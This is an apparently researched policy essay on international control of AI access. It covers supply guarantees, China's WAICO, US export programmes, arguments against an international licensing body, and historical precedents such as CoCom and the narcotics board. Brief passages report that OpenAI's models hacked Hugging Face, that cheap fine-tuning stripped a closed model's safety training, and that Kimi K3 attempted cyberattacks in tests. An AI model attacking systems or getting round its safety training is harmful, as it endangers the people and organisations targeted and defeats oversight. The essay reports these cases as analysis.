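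Suppose a Portuguese hospital network relies on an American model and the US government decides to cut off foreign users. Under a guarantee, the US would file its reason with the clearinghouse, choosing from a published list that might include confirmed misuse, stolen weights and a newly discovered danger. It would then consult Portugal for perhaps two weeks. In an emergency it could act first and explain within three days. A panel would publish its view of whether the reason fitted the list, but could not order the US to restore the service. The hospitals might keep their access during the dispute, and Portugal might have the right to buy a replacement from another participating supplier at an agreed price.

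The replacement would have to come from a different developer. In June, businesses that used Anthropic's models through several large cloud platforms lost access on all of them at once, because the developer was responsible for complying. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to have at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight model stored at home, and to practise switching between them.

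Ho and colleagues mention another precedent, the IAEA's fuel bank, which holds reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. A clearinghouse could similarly keep a data centre in reserve with a good open model installed. Unlike reactor fuel, which keeps for years, AI models date quickly. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a developer in 2026 could spend under ten million dollars to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. The reserve would therefore be fairly cheap to renew but always some way behind the best systems. It would still be good enough for sorting security logs or reviewing code, which Woodward and Rogoyski think don't need the best models.

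Supplier states have some reasons to sign. American developers earn a growing share of their income abroad, and an unexplained cut-off drives customers to rivals. Some dependent states also control things the suppliers need. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has the chip manufacturer TSMC. Togo has nothing comparable, so a clearinghouse that bargained for many small countries together would probably help Togo more than the Netherlands.

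The list of permitted reasons would be the hardest part to negotiate. It has to let a supplier stop a dangerous user quickly, or the safeguards in the brokered contracts will be ineffective. If it includes "national security" without defining it, a supplier could cite that reason in a tariff dispute, and the guarantee would offer very little protection.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

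China has already founded an international organisation that promises wider access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a Carnegie Endowment essay of May 2026 described the proposal as light on logistical and administrative details. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it is based. They included Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Nine more, including Vietnam and Iran, had joined by mid-August.

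China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works for the benefit of all humanity. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xi also pledged 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. In November China became the first member to ratify the agreement. In *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Cao and Sun (2026) quote a ministry spokesman as saying that WAICO would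 concentrate on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in the Global South.

The RCC, a communications organisation of mostly post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. These functions are closest to matching suppliers with recipients, and they include neither a register of transfers nor a guarantee of supply. WAICO's members have reason to want a guarantee, because three months after the signing China proposed export controls of its own that would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas.

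American critics see WAICO as a way for China to spread its influence. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Chinese AI rules carry the Communist Party's political preferences. Their examples include a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", such as territorial claims. If other countries adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there and American companies will face higher costs. They allow that China's engagement may be more show than substance but think it still earns goodwill, and they want Washington to take part in multilateral bodies. They wrote two months before the signing and relied mainly on China's domestic rules, so their article is better evidence of what Beijing might promote through WAICO than of what WAICO will do.

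The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) complains more bluntly that China put "World" in the name and left out the United States. It prefers a statement on emerging technologies that the G20's innovation ministers, including China's, agreed to in September.

Washington has been building its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips, AI models and critical minerals. It began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August 2026. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a draft letter from the State Department to 35 partner countries. The draft warns that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations. The letter does not mention China, and Washington had not sent it by August 19, according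 to ChinaTechNews's *China's AI alliance keeps growing* (2026). Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both groups.

A clearinghouse needs both main suppliers, the United States and China, to join or at least tolerate it. If Washington punished countries for also joining a Chinese body, many would hesitate to file details of American chips with an organisation in which China had a seat. They might worry less if the organisation only kept records and set no standards, since its expectations would then be less likely to conflict with those of either country's group.

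### The American AI Exports Program

The United States also brokers transfers, but only for its own suppliers. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, models, applications and cybersecurity. The government selects some of these packages and supports them with loans, faster export licences and diplomatic help.

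The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, analysed the programme in a December 2025 submission that it later updated. The two agencies likely to finance the programme have about $305 billion to spend over six years on everything they support, including roads and power stations, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Diplomats are also scarce, and the Emirati deals took a year of intensive negotiation. The programme's request for proposals, due in October 2025, was months late when IFP wrote.

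The American programme does much of the matching that Ho and colleagues want, and could do it with far more money than a new international body is likely to have. But its purpose is different, as IFP states openly that the programme seeks to shut out Chinese competitors. IFP recommends American-run cloud services over chip sales partly because they tie customers to American infrastructure and let the provider revoke access. Customers would then depend on a provider that could cut them off, which is the risk a guarantee is supposed to address. IFP acknowledges that most countries want American technology "but not American dependency". It suggests local data centres, encryption that protects data during processing, and tools that let governments test American models themselves, but none of these would stop the US government from ending the supply.

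Woodward and Rogoyski would include continuity guarantees and fallback purchase rights in such packages. This may be the quickest way to get a guarantee, because a buyer can ask for one while the seller still wants the contract. But priorities in Washington can conflict. IFP named Brazil and Indonesia among the markets the programme should focus on, and in November 2026 BIS imposed its new licence requirement on chips bound for both countries.

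IFP's evidence also supports Ho and colleagues' doubt about access. Many governments have grand ambitions for AI but little idea how they would use it, so a broker of any nationality could easily supply computing power that nobody uses. A one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya has reportedly stalled.

### Would notices be honest, safe and useful?

Exporters would have reasons to file false notices. A company could split a sale to stay below the threshold or describe a military laboratory as a university, and comparing the two countries' reports would expose only some of this. A better answer is to give buyers a reason to want accurate notices. If a guarantee covered only correctly reported contracts, a hospital or a bank would insist on a correct report. An army that valued secrecy more than the guarantee would not, so the register would be most complete for the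 buyers that worry other countries least.

Rivals would certainly read whatever notices they could. China might learn where an American ally was building a military data centre, or the United States might learn which Chinese companies were expanding abroad. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar fear about inspections, and think that information security and automated monitoring could reduce it. Large commercial sites have little secrecy left to protect. The Emirates have announced a five-gigawatt AI campus, and the size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, some 550,000 chips, is public. The harm would come mostly from notices about governments and smaller companies. Members could delay those notices or make them vaguer, but a licensing officer could do little with a warning that came a year late and didn't name the buyer.

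The most serious doubt is whether a record changes what anyone does. A clearinghouse could have told Finland about the British refusal in the quantum refrigerator case, but Finland might still have had no legal way to stop the sale. Notice helps a government that is able to stop a sale and has some wish to. The Financial Action Task Force shows that this can still achieve a lot. Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside it follow its standards on money laundering because they consider the standards to be in their own interest.

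Publicity might do more to restrain cut-offs. A government that ends an ally's access still has to deal with that ally afterwards, and an unfavourable opinion from a neutral panel would help the ally's politicians argue for buying elsewhere. A duty to file reasons with the clearinghouse might have led American officials in June to check first whether weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it probably would not have stopped an administration that believed it faced an emergency.

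A register could also make stronger controls easier to introduce later. After several years of notices, officials would know what normal trade looks like and which buyers appear repeatedly, as a licensing body would need to. Governments that want such a body may therefore welcome a clearinghouse as a first step. For the same reason, a supplier state determined never to accept an international veto may refuse to file notices.

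## The view that no international body should control access to AI

A government that expects a register of transfers to grow into a licensing body has reason to oppose both. It can make three independent arguments: that restricting access makes AI less safe, that controls on copyable software fail, and that a body with power over access would itself be dangerous. The US government, the most powerful opponent of such a body, relies mostly on the third argument and itself restricts foreign access to AI.

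### Restriction can reduce safety

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that limits on open-weight models can increase the dangers that governments hope to reduce. The argument has four steps:

1. Most countries cannot train advanced models, so published weights are their main route to AI that they control themselves.
2. If governments close that route, people still want the technology and look for it elsewhere.
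3. They turn to smuggled chips, private copies and foreign services, which are harder to monitor.
4. Restriction without a supervised alternative therefore costs the authorities a lot of oversight and may remove little of the risk.

The evidence for the first step is good. Only 30 countries have public cloud facilities with AI chips. The United States and China together host 49 public cloud regions with these chips, and the rest of the world has 52.

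For the second and third steps, Gomes cites DeepSeek R1, a strong open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American chip controls. The US Justice Department also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that their staff were using prohibited AI tools.

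This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions made anyone less safe. An employee defying a company ban on chatbots is weak evidence of how a terrorist group looking for a model would behave. The smuggling case leaves out the buyers who gave up, because nobody counts them. The fourth step is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the harm done with and without restrictions, which Gomes does not do.

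The argument is more concrete in cybersecurity. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An attacker can do that with a second-best model, and the safeguards on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, did not stop it from attempting attacks in government tests. A defender has more use for the best model, because it may find flaws that nobody else has noticed. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. When the US order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, their security teams lost a leading model for almost three weeks, while attackers could still use Chinese ones.

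A licensing body could, however, approve defenders first, much as Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, so that they could repair software before attackers obtained the same ability. Many attackers also lack skill and patience, so a restriction might stop them even if a foreign intelligence service could easily evade it.

The argument is weaker still for biological weapons. A software company can release a fix within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks when a model has extreme capabilities.

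Restricting open weights would not fix a related weakness in closed models. Researchers removed the safety training from one of OpenAI's closed models by training it further on ten examples through the company's service, for less than 20 cents. But the provider of a closed model can at least shut down the attacker's account.

Gomes proposes building controls into chips and placing them under a multilateral body similar to the IAEA, rather than having governments leave AI alone. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered copies, and lose some of their abilities if they missed a regular check-in. The check-in rule is a milder form of the offline licensing that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe. Opponents of any international body can use the paradox to support their view only if they also believe that such supervision would not work or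 that nobody could be trusted to run it.

### The export limits on encryption

A control on copyable software has to stop every leak, because one copy abroad can be used to make more. The usual example is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, partly because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

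From 1992, companies could fairly easily export products with 40-bit encryption keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper has to try. Netscape offered its web browser in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted at the export strength in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

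By then anyone abroad could get something better for free. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published a later version of the code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into their computers.

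American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors with stronger encryption. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. The United States dropped most of its own controls in January 2000, when it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most countries, and the Wassenaar members lifted the 64-bit limit later that year.

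The limits also harmed Americans. Many web servers still supported the weak export keys long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using them. But the controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption by several years, and the intelligence agencies may have thought that delay justified the controls.

Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, which is why Gomes describes them as closer to encryption than to centrifuges.

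But strong encryption ran on an ordinary personal computer, whereas a leading model needs scarce chips to train and to run. Governments can therefore control the chips, or decide whether to allow a model's release while its weights are still private. They had no comparable opportunity with encryption, because the main methods had been in print since the 1970s.

That advantage shrinks over time for any given level of ability. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and people now run smaller open models on their own computers. So the encryption case is a strong argument against a body that licenses published or small models, but a much weaker one against a body that licenses large shipments of chips.

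### A body with power over access could be dangerous

An international body that can refuse someone access to AI has to know who is using it and be able to stop them. Whoever controlled the body would have that power too, and governments, companies and groups of states all have reasons to want it. If the body covered every major supplier, a person or country it refused would have nowhere else to get access. On this argument, misuse of the body's power to refuse access could do more harm than misuse of the same power by any single supplier.

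The most frightening possibility is that governments would capture such a body. Gomes cites a 2024 analysis by Vipra, who warns that effective controls on chips would let governments watch and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, and that surveillance tools tend to spread beyond their original purpose. A body set up to stop the training of dangerous models could later come under pressure from governments to cut off dissidents or a rival's industry.

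Leading companies would probably capture such a body more quietly. They employ many of the experts who would have to write its thresholds and tests, and a complicated licence that a large company can easily afford may keep a small one out of the market. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, makes a similar complaint in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argues that AI policy focused on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries. He adds that safety becomes an excuse for centralisation, which raises the danger of "tyrannical control".

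A bloc of states could take control of a licensing body through ordinary voting. On November 25, 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia proposed the draft, according to the newspaper Vedomosti. The United States and the European Union objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The resolution does not restrict access to AI, but a licensing body with the same voting rule could overrule most of the countries that supply the technology.

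A stricter voting rule would help. The draft won 58 percent of the yes and no votes, so it would have failed under the two-thirds majority that the chemical weapons inspectorate generally uses. Gomes suggests further safeguards. Several parties would have to sign any order to restrict chips, just as some nuclear weapons need two people to unlock them. Independent auditors would check a permanent log of every decision, the powers would expire unless members renewed them, and civil society groups would have seats and could challenge decisions.

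These measures would make it hard for one government or company to abuse the system secretly. They would protect less against abuse that most members supported, and each extra signature required would slow the body in an emergency. Opponents have a good case against giving an international body a remote off-switch for chips. Their case is weaker against a body that can only refuse new shipments, because its mistakes would not shut down existing data centres, and weaker still against a clearinghouse, which cannot refuse anyone.

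### The US government's position

The United States once led international work on AI. In March 2024 it sponsored a UN resolution that drew on voluntary safety commitments from American companies, according to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024). The Trump administration reversed this position. When the United States opposed a resolution on military AI in 2025, it told the UN's disarmament committee that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It had voted for a similar resolution the year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, but this time it voted no alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi.

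The United States has also opposed bodies with no power to regulate. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a panel of 40 scientists who will summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. According to the United Nations, the American delegate called the panel and a related series of talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* found that the United States was alone in pushing back at those talks. Since the United States objects to a panel that only summarises research, it would probably also object to an international register of chip sales.

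Later that month, Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and he offered other countries American technology as a way to gain "real AI sovereignty".

On June 25 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Commerce Department's order barring every foreigner from Anthropic's two newest models was still in force that day.

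President Trump repeated the position twice in the autumn. In September he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). On November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In the same remarks he called AI "almost completely good" but said leaders had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully.

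The United States has taken two steps toward international cooperation on AI, but neither gives anyone else a say over American exports. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that it signed the New Delhi summit's declaration after refusing to sign the previous year's in Paris. In September 2026 it agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Washington will evidently exchange some information about AI with its main rival, but it wants to do so directly.

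### Which arguments also count against national controls?

The argument that restriction reduces safety applies at least as strongly to national controls. When one government refuses a sale, the buyer can go to another supplier with looser rules, which is the displacement that Gomes describes. A body that included every major supplier would leave the buyer fewer alternatives. A single government also issued the June order, the best example of a restriction that hurt defenders.

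The encryption argument counts about equally against US and international controls, because neither Washington nor an international agency can recall a published file. The United States cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, whereas an agreement among many countries could at least prevent publication in all of them. But one capable country outside the agreement would be enough to defeat it, and the Wassenaar limit on encryption lasted only two years.

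The argument from capture also applies in part to national governments. In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, which is hard to explain as a security measure. A foreign buyer has no vote in Washington and few ways to appeal. But that buyer can try a Chinese supplier, and a new administration can drop a bad rule, as happened with the diffusion framework. Only an international body poses the danger of a single authority that covers all suppliers and is difficult to abolish.

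Someone who fully accepts the first two arguments should therefore oppose American export controls too. The US government does not oppose them, and Kratsios's complaint about isolating developing countries also applies to its own November rule on chips for Brazil and Indonesia.

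## Whether states would let an outside body decide

Several times, governments have let an outside body decide what their companies could sell abroad or what another country could buy. Most of these bodies belonged to a group of governments, and only one consisted of independent experts. Governments accepted very different terms in each case, and those terms matter more for AI than the fact that they agreed at all.

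### CoCom and sales to the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, started work in Paris in January 1950. Its members wanted to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its allies, and soon from China too. CoCom had no treaty. By its last years, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

Members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. If that government favoured the sale, it asked the committee for an exception, and every other member had to agree. By the late 1970s members were filing more than a thousand requests a year, and the committee granted most of them. The United States, which pressed hardest for strict controls, was also a frequent applicant. After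 the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States announced it would oppose exceptions for the Soviet Union, and kept to that policy for most of the next decade.

The allies had strong reasons to accept an American veto. They feared the Soviet Union and relied on American troops and, in the early years, American aid. Countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose that aid under a 1951 US law. Even so, the allies sometimes acted against American wishes. In 1957 Britain announced that it would no longer restrict trade with China more strictly than trade with the Soviet Union, and most other members followed.

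CoCom closed on March 31, 1994, because the Soviet bloc it targeted no longer existed. Its members could have kept the veto when they designed its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, but they chose to let the exporting state decide on every sale. Most of the same governments had accepted the veto for 44 years, so their choice is fairly strong evidence that they tolerated it only because of the Soviet threat.

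### The board that caps drug imports

The International Narcotics Control Board is the closest to a neutral body in this group. Its 13 members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments, although governments nominate ten of them and the World Health Organization nominates the other three. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects them for five years.

Each year governments estimate how much morphine, fentanyl and other controlled drugs their hospitals and drug makers will need. The board examines the estimates, asks about any that look wrong, and publishes them. If it cannot agree with a government, it may publish its own estimate. It also makes estimates for countries that send none. Exporting countries must then refuse shipments that would take the importing country over its total.

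Suppose a country's estimated need for morphine is 100 kilograms and it has already imported 90. A foreign manufacturer applies to send another 20. The exporting government has to refuse, or wait until the buyer's government files a higher estimate and explains why. The board never sees the individual sale, because national authorities on both sides issue the permits.

The board does this for more than 200 countries and territories, and its predecessors ran a similar system from the 1930s. It also runs an online system through which exporters' governments announce shipments of chemicals that traffickers could turn into drugs. Governments send roughly 30,000 of these notices a year, and the importing government can object before the goods leave.

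The estimates have worked well against diversion. Traffickers now rarely get narcotics from lawful international trade and make or grow their own instead. But the system has also contributed to a lack of pain relief in many poor countries, which file very low estimates, though weak health systems and fear of addiction probably contribute more than the board does.

Under an AI version of the system used for morphine, each government would estimate how much computing power it needs, and exporters would sell it no more than that. A country can work out its need for morphine from its number of patients, and it gains no military advantage by having more than its neighbours. Demand for chips has no such limit, so every government with ambitions in AI would file an enormous estimate. A board that cut an estimate would be deciding how powerful that country could become.

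### Iraq's purchases under sanctions

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq and set up a committee to supervise the ban. The committee had the same 15 members as the Council and made its decisions by consensus. Most of its cases came after December 1996, when Iraq began selling oil under the oil-for-food programme. Buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled, and Iraq could spend the money on civilian goods.

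Under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, Iraq chose its suppliers and agreed contracts with them. The supplier's government sent each contract to the UN, whose staff checked it and passed it to the Security Council's sanctions committee. Any committee member could then put the contract on hold indefinitely. About 3,600 companies sold Iraq goods worth $34.5 billion through the programme. By the spring of 2002, members were holding more than 2,000 contracts worth over $5 billion, and the United States had placed most of the holds. Many of these contracts were for water, electricity and oil production equipment, which American officials thought Iraq might use for weapons.

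The delays became so unpopular that in May 2002 the Council reversed the default. UN staff could now approve any contract that didn't include items from a list of sensitive goods more than 300 pages long, and the committee saw only the contracts that did. The United States gave up its power to hold up ordinary goods, probably because support for the sanctions as a whole was collapsing.

The committee was much less careful about fraud. UN staff flagged about 70 contracts with suspicious prices, and no member put any of them on hold for that reason. An independent inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found in 2005 that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in bribes and illegal surcharges involving more than 2,200 companies. Members used their vetoes for what their own governments cared about, which included weapons but not inflated prices.

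The Council lifted the trade ban in May 2003, after the American-led invasion, and the programme closed that November.

### Iran's procurement channel

The July 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure for Iran to buy sensitive goods lawfully. Security Council Resolution 2231 gave the procedure legal force, and it began in January 2016. It covered most items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists, whether Iran wanted them for its nuclear programme or for a civilian factory.

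A state whose company wanted to sell such an item sent a proposal to the Security Council, describing the goods, the end user and the end use. The Council forwarded it to a working group of Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and Iran, with the EU as coordinator. The group had up to 30 working days to make a recommendation, and one disapproval was normally enough to block it. The Council then had a few days to object. The supplier state also had to secure the right to check how Iran used the goods.

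States sent in only about 40 proposals in the first three years, and the Council approved roughly two thirds. The number was small partly because Western companies and banks had little desire to deal with Iran while other US sanctions remained. With so few proposals, nobody learned how the channel would cope with a heavy caseload.

The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the agreement at first, as international inspectors confirmed, but reduced its compliance as American pressure grew. The channel formally remained in place without the United States, its most important member, until September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions. Russia and China say this step was invalid.

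The three countries could do that because the 2015 negotiators had designed the process so that a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them. If a participant complained of serious violations, the old sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not use its own veto to protect Iran. A licensing body for AI could similarly make a buyer's permission expire unless the board extends it.

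### A failed plan, a trade ban and a register

The most ambitious proposal came from the United States. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and license the rest. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and did not trust an authority in which the United States would have had a friendly majority. The commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

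The Chemical Weapons Convention uses trade to pressure countries that stay outside. Since it took effect in 1997, its members may not sell the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-members, and in 2000 the ban expanded to a second group that industry uses more widely. For a third group, a member must get a certificate from the buyer's government stating the end use. No international official approves any sale. The pressure affected even the United States, where chemical companies told the Senate that staying out could cost them about $600 million a year in exports. The convention now has 193 members.

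The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, covers living genetically modified organisms. Before the first shipment of a modified seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country, which has 270 days to decide. Governments post their decisions in an online register, the Biosafety Clearing-House. The importing country alone makes the decision, which suited the many countries that worried about modified crops. Large exporters of these crops, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, never joined. The United States has still put some of its own regulatory decisions in the register, so a supplier that rejects a treaty may still be willing to share information through it.

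### What the seven have in common

| | Whose trade did it restrict? | Did suppliers keep a veto? | Could officials count the goods? | Did the great powers agree on the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | The Soviet bloc's and China's | Yes, every member | Mostly | The Western ones did, and the targets had no seat |
| Narcotics board | Every country's | They may refuse a sale but may not exceed the cap | Yes, by weight | Yes |
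| Iraq committee | Iraq's | Those on the Security Council did | Yes, by contract | Yes in 1990, less each year after |
| Iran channel | Iran's | The main powers did, and so did Iran | Yes | Yes, until 2018 |
| Baruch Plan | Every country's | No | Uranium, yes | Yes, but not on who should disarm first |
| Chemical weapons trade limits | Non-members' | Fixed rules, with no vote on sales | Yes, by weight | Yes |
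| Biosafety register | Every member's | The importer decides | By shipment | No |

Three of the bodies approved sales one at a time. Each targeted a single state or bloc, and the leading powers involved kept a veto. Systems that apply to everyone have used a fixed rule, a cap that starts from the country's own estimate, or the importer's consent. The Baruch Plan, which failed, was the only one to combine universal coverage with an international licence and no veto.

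Most proposals for a neutral AI body would therefore ask states for something new. The body would judge individual sales to every buyer, including sales between suppliers. Supporters can fairly reply that seven cases are few, and that each system was new when governments first accepted it. Still, governments have usually refused to give an outside body this kind of authority.

AI chips are fairly easy to count, at least compared with model weights. Washington and Beijing only partly agree on the danger, because each fears the other's progress as well as terrorists. The Baruch Plan is the only earlier universal system that had to deal with this mutual fear.

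The chemical weapons rules may be the most useful model for AI, because they don't require a vote on each sale. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work in much the same way. It would put pressure on outsiders to join only if members made most of the chips and outsiders valued those chips more than their freedom to stay out.

### Three voting rules with the United States and China inside

Imagine a licensing board of 15 states. The United States and five allies hold six seats, China and three partners hold four, and countries that side with neither, such as India and Kenya, hold five. An American company applies to sell chips to a data centre in the Gulf, and China objects. A Chinese company applies to sell chips to Pakistan, and the United States objects.

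If approval must be unanimous, both sales fail. Each power would soon see that it could get its own exports approved by voting for the other's, so the board might go from blocking every sale to approving every sale, with little regard for safety in either case. Smaller members could also bargain with their vetoes. India, for example, could block every sale to Pakistan until it got something in return.

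The Security Council's list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida shows how unanimity works when both powers have to agree. The members have agreed on several hundred names, but China blocked the listing of Masood Azhar, the head of a militant group based in Pakistan, for about ten years before relenting in 2019.

The board could also reverse the rule, so that a sale goes ahead unless every member votes to stop it. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings in trade disputes this way. The exporting state could then block any refusal of its own sales, so the board would refuse almost nothing.

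With a supplier veto, only states that make the chips or other scarce inputs can block a sale. India can no longer block Pakistan's orders, but the United States and China can still block each other's sales, so both sales fail again. A narrower veto would let each supplier block only exports of its own products. Neither power could then be forced to sell, which is Washington's main concern, and a majority of the board would decide on the sales that the supplier favoured. States would still argue about who counts as a supplier, since China would oppose giving Taiwan a seat.

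A qualified majority removes the individual vetoes. Under a two-thirds rule, approval takes ten of the 15 votes. The American side has six, so it needs four of the five unaligned countries to approve the Gulf sale. If each of them has an even chance of voting yes, independently of the others, the sale passes about 19 percent of the time. If each has an 80 percent chance, it passes about 74 percent of the time. China's side has four votes and would reach only nine with all five unaligned countries, so the sale to Pakistan cannot pass without an American ally.

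China would reject those seats. If each side had six seats and unaligned countries had three, neither side could reach the ten votes needed for a two-thirds majority without support from the other, so each could veto any decision. If the board required only a simple majority of eight, either side could win by persuading two of the three unaligned countries. India, Kenya and one other state would then decide whether American companies could sell billions of dollars' worth of chips, and it is hard to imagine the US Senate ratifying that.

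Weighted voting is another way to write a veto into the rules. The International Monetary Fund requires 85 percent of the votes for its most important decisions, and the United States holds about 16.5 percent, so it can block them alone. An AI board that weighted votes by computing power would protect the United States at least as well, and probably China too.

Any rule that both powers would sign would probably either let each power block the other's sales or let each power ignore the board. The board could still refuse buyers that neither power gains much from supplying, such as terrorist groups, though Azhar's case suggests that the powers would sometimes protect a friend.

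### Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

Many governments now want some kind of international institution for AI, but few of them control the supply. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on September 21, calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML. The United States, China, Japan and South Korea are not on the list. The text does not mention approving transfers, and it warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI.

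Two days later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, addressed the Security Council. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and later a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. As Roytburg describes them, neither proposal would have an international body approve exports.

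Others at the meeting worried about losing access. Pakistan said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said that when OpenAI's models hacked the company during the summer, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them for defence. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue's, Amodei's and Altman's ideas of safety all suit their businesses, since Delangue sells services around open models and the other two sell access to closed ones.

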